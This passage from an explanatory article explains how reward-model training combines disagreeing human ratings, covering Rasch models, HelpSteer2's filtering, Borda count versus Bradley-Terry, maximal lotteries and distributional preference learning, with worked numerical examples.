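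The estimated thresholds can also reveal a faulty scale, because they should rise from one answer to the next. If one falls below the threshold before it, the answer between them is never the most likely choice, whatever the comment. Sachdeva and Boudol found thresholds out of order when nine AI models answered the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. The models still agreed closely on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so close agreement doesn't prove that raters use all the categories as intended.

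The model's main weakness is that it gives each rater a single severity. It does not adjust for how widely each rater spreads their scores, and it assumes that a severe rater is equally severe about everything. The AI models in the study ranked comments much as people did (a correlation of 0.92), but they needed far more extreme content before reporting dehumanization, violence or calls for genocide. On questions about respect and insult, the spacing was similar to people's, so no single correction for severity would convert one set of scores into the other.

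Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat such a misfit as information about the raters or the questions, and don't adjust the model to remove it. A developer can do the same. A rater whose scores fit badly may be careless, or may like responses that others dislike.

### What scores reveal when the scales are arbitrary

Standardizing and Rasch models both assume that people's scales differ in simple ways. When that seems doubtful, a common recommendation is to use only each rater's ranking of the responses, not the scores. Wang and Shah prove that scores remain useful even if nothing is known about how people use the scale.

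In the basic case, there are two responses and two raters. Each rater scores one response, and a coin toss decides who gets which. The raters can use the scale in any way, as long as each would give the better response a higher score. Neither rater scores both responses, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time.

Choosing the response with the higher score isn't guaranteed to do better. If one rater always gives higher scores than the other, this rule picks whatever the generous rater happened to get. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case, but a rule that includes some chance does. If the scores differ by $g$, it picks the response with the higher score with probability

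$$\frac{1+w(g)}{2},\qquad\text{for example with } w(g)=\frac{g}{1+g}$$

The rule treats larger gaps as more reliable. Suppose the generous rater would give the better response 0.8 and the worse one 0.7, while the severe rater would give them 0.3 and 0.2.

| Who scores the better response | Its score | Score of the worse response | Gap | Chance of picking the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous rater | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% |
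| Severe rater | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 36% |

The rule is right 52% of the time on average. The gap between the scores is larger when the better response has the higher score, because the generous rater has then scored the better response and the severe rater the worse one. This holds for any two scales that preserve order, so the rule always does at least slightly better than guessing.

The result extends to larger groups in which each rater sees only one of the two responses, as in the example of responses A and B. Applying the randomized rule to pairs of raters and taking a majority vote is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. The mean, the median, and a count of wins between paired raters lack this guarantee, however many people rate. Another theorem covers the case where each rater scores two items from a longer list and every true order is equally likely. In that case, a method that uses the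 scores does better than any method that uses only the rankings.

But the randomized rule gives up a lot of accuracy for this guarantee. In a simulation with two raters who both used the scale perfectly, it was right a little over 60% of the time, while choosing the higher score would always have been right. When one rater scored a full point too high, the rule's accuracy fell to about 55%. Real raters' scales are rarely as unfavorable as the theorem allows, so a developer who can assign responses at random will do better with averages or a Rasch model.

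The theorem is useful mainly as an argument for keeping scores. Wang and Shah limit it to careful evaluations such as peer review. People who spend only seconds on each judgment may give scores that contradict their own rankings, and ranking is often quicker. For longer judgments, a developer who plans to train on rankings should still keep the scores, since they can be turned into rankings later but can't be recovered from rankings alone.

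### Filtering out disagreement

NVIDIA handled disagreement in HelpSteer2 by removing most of it. Three people first scored each response from 0 to 4. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored it, and Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most. They also clarified the guidelines, had at least two people review each annotation, and removed raters who often disagreed with others. Finally, they dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which raters still differed by more than 2 points. Agreement rose at each stage, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes large differences most:

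| Stage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| After the improvements | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| After dropping the remaining disagreements | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Clearer guidelines and better checks probably removed real errors, but part of the increase is automatic because the procedure selects scores that agree. Even five people scoring at random would pass the test of having three scores within 2 points of each other, because on a five-point scale at least three of any five scores must fall in either the bottom two categories or the top three.

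The procedure can also make raters look unanimous about a response that divides them. Suppose 60% of people would give a response a 5 and 40% would give it a 1, on a 1-to-5 scale. Whenever the first three raters disagree, the procedure adds two more and keeps three scores from the majority. The dataset then shows three 5s for 68% of such responses and three 1s for the other 32%. The average also rises from 3.40 to 3.73, because 68% of the recorded scores are 5s, although only 60% of people would give a 5.

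Wang and colleagues tolerated differences of up to 2 points partly because they recognized that raters can disagree out of personal preference as well as misunderstanding of the task. The agreement figures can't show how much of each kind of disagreement they removed. Filtering improved the RewardBench score in the later HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, but that benchmark's questions have clear right answers, so removing errors raises the score while losing minority opinions hardly lowers it.

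Removing raters who contradict themselves is safer than removing raters who contradict others, because a person who gives the same unpopular score twice probably means it. Developers should also store every rating, so they can later train on the average of them all or look for responses that divide people.

### The rule decides the winner

A developer who has kept the disagreement can summarize it in several ways. In the example, most users think response A is good, while response B has many admirers and many critics. The table uses the ratings that all users would give, so neither selection nor differences in scale use affect it.

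| Summary | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.65 | 3.40 | A |
| Median | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Share of 5s (higher is better) | 5% | 35% | B |
| Share of 1s (lower is better) | 0% | 20% | A |

More data wouldn't change any of these results, so the developer has to choose a rule based on what the AI model is for. In medical advice, a response that fails one user in five is hard to defend, which favors the share of 1s. Someone who wants a joke can ask for another if the first isn't funny, so the share of 5s may be a better guide for jokes.

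The rules also differ in how much they depend on the scale. Unlike the mean, the median doesn't treat the steps between categories as equal, but it ignores how strongly people at either end feel and often produces ties on a five-point scale. The share of 5s depends only on where people set the threshold for a 5, so it is very sensitive to the wording of the top label.

A developer can build any of these rules into the training of a reward model by changing the loss. For example, a model trained with absolute error instead of squared error learns to predict the median rating instead of the mean. To predict the share of 5s, the developer can replace each 5 with a 1 and every other rating with a 0, then train the model to predict the probability of a 1. Most developers who train on ratings use squared error, and so choose the mean.

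### Predicting a distribution instead of a number

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, train reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each response rather than a single number. Such a model could represent the spread of scores for A and B (standard deviations of 0.65 and 1.53) as well as their means.

Comparisons can reveal this spread if each response is compared with several others. A single even split of votes is ambiguous, because it can mean that nobody cares or that everybody cares and they disagree. But a response that divides people beats better responses more often, and loses to worse ones more often, than a typical response with the same mean. Suppose people's values for each response follow independent normal distributions, and a typical response has a standard deviation of 0.5. Against a typical response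 whose mean is 1.5 higher, another typical response wins only 2% of the time, while one with a standard deviation of 2 wins 23% of the time. Estimating the spread this way depends on the assumed distributions, so ratings by many people are a more direct way to measure it.

The spread can show that the data is missing something important. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context, meaning anything that influences people's judgments but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They measure it with $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. For A and B together, $r^2$ would be only about 1%, because the two means are close and individual opinions vary widely.

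Their main test used a dataset that mixes ratings made under two sets of instructions. One set told raters to prefer helpful and honest responses, and the other told them to prefer responses that didn't comply with harmful requests. The reward model isn't given the instructions behind each rating. A detailed answer to a harmful request scores well under one set and badly under the other, so the model predicts a wide spread of scores for it. When the researchers penalized wide spreads, they report, the reward model gave jailbroken responses (ones that evade a chatbot's safety rules) the higher score much less often.

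Caution is sensible when the spread comes from a conflict between helpfulness and safety. But the same penalty would apply to B even if people merely disagree about its sense of humor, and to responses whose ratings vary because raters were careless. A developer should therefore find out why a group of responses has a wide spread before penalizing it.

### Comparisons as an election

Developers who train on comparisons also use a rule for combining opinions, although they rarely choose it deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting amounts to the average win rate:

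$$\text{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can fit any set of rewards, and the same number of comparisons for every pair.

The main idea of the proof is short. When the loss is as low as possible, the predicted average win rate of each response equals its actual one:

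$$\sum_b\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_b p(a,b)$$

The left side grows with $r_a$, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward. The full proof adds a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a solution. If the developer compares some pairs more often than others, a response's win rates against the opponents it faces more often count more, as in the circular example from Pukdee and colleagues.

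Win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. For the others, this information may determine whether they can afford college.

Suppose 80% of users value a response without the information 0.1 more than one with it, and 20% value the one with it 3 more. Including the information is better by 0.52 on average. But a reward model trained on comparisons gives the response that includes it a reward 1.39 lower, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds against that response by about a million. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that regression on scores would recover the average value, but only if scores mean the same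 for every user. Scale use therefore matters even to a developer who cares mainly about real disagreement.

The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe five people who rank three colors:

| People | Favorite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Red | Green | Blue |
| Three | Blue | Red | Green |

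Three of the five like blue best. But across all pairs, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda count. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes scores red 0.31 higher than blue and predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although only 40% do.

Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. Green is nobody's favorite, yet adding it makes red win, because everyone prefers red to green but not everyone prefers blue to green. So in reward modeling, the poor responses a developer includes in the comparisons can affect which good response gets the highest reward.

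Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, red would get only 4 votes and blue would win with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this incentive. Paid raters may not care enough to misreport, but organized groups might if a developer trained on votes from a public website.

### Maximal lotteries

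Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a maximal lottery, a voting rule that can give several options a chance. Let $M_{ab}$ be the number of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $\pi$ such that

$$\sum_{a,b}\pi(a)\,M_{ab}\,\pi'(b)\ge 0$$

for every other set of probabilities $\pi'$. In other words, if one response is drawn from $\pi$ and another from any rival $\pi'$, the response from $\pi$ gets at least half of the votes on average.

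If one option beats every other in a majority vote, it gets a probability of 100%. In the color example, blue gets 100% whether or not green is included. In the earlier circular example, X, Y and Z each get a third. With balanced data, the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal rewards, but small random errors in training could make the AI model favor one of them arbitrarily.

A developer can approximate a maximal lottery without listing all possible responses. In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer trains an AI model to write responses that people prefer to those of a competing model that is also improving. This requires a model that predicts which of any two responses people will prefer, instead of one that gives each response a reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the method leads to a maximal lottery, and report that in controlled experiments it followed majorities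 and handled circular preferences and irrelevant options better than standard RLHF.

But a maximal lottery, like the Borda count, ignores the strength of preferences, so it would leave out the Pell Grant information entirely. It can also magnify a narrow lead. If B beat A in direct comparisons as narrowly as it did when random users rated each response, a maximal lottery between the two would always choose B, whereas training on the Bradley-Terry reward would favor B only slightly. A penalty for moving away from the original AI model would reduce this effect. For products where a minority has much more at stake than the majority, measuring how much people care helps more than changing the voting rule.

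### Reward models where people disagree

Most datasets have too few ratings per response to show how reward models handle divided opinion. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They also collected 25 graded comparisons for each of 500 pairs of responses. They then tested six reward models that ranked near the top of the original RewardBench.

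The rewards correlated weakly with people's average ratings (0.33 on average, ranging from 0.08 to 0.46), even before the researchers looked at disagreement. Doing well on RewardBench's clear-cut questions seems to carry over only weakly to prompts with many good answers.

Jiang and colleagues then kept only the responses on which people disagreed most, using several measures of disagreement. The table shows the average correlation for the six reward models.

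| Measure of disagreement | Top 120 | Top 90 | Top 60 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (how evenly ratings spread over the scale) | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Chance that two raters differ | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Share of raters outside the most common rating | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

They conclude that reward models match human judgments less well where people disagree, probably because most training examples have clearer answers. The first two measures fit this conclusion, but the third shows no decline. With only 30 responses, a correlation also has a margin of error of about 0.36.

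Part of the decline may be automatic. Entropy is highest when ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, which gives a mean of 3. The most divided responses therefore tend to have similar means, leaving little variation for a reward model to predict. The comparisons have the same problem, because when people split evenly there is hardly any average preference to match. The correlation for the reward model that did best on the comparisons fell from 0.40 on all pairs to 0.17 on the 65% with the most disagreement.

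A better test would compare responses that have the same mean rating but different spreads. If a reward model consistently scores the divisive ones higher or lower, training will push the AI model toward or away from them, even though people rate both kinds equally on average. This test needs many ratings per response. With three raters, there is a 51% chance that nobody gives B a 1, so the test would often miss its critics. With 25, that chance is 0.4%. But even 25 ratings of each response would put the means of A and B in the right order only about 77% of the time, so the test also needs many responses.
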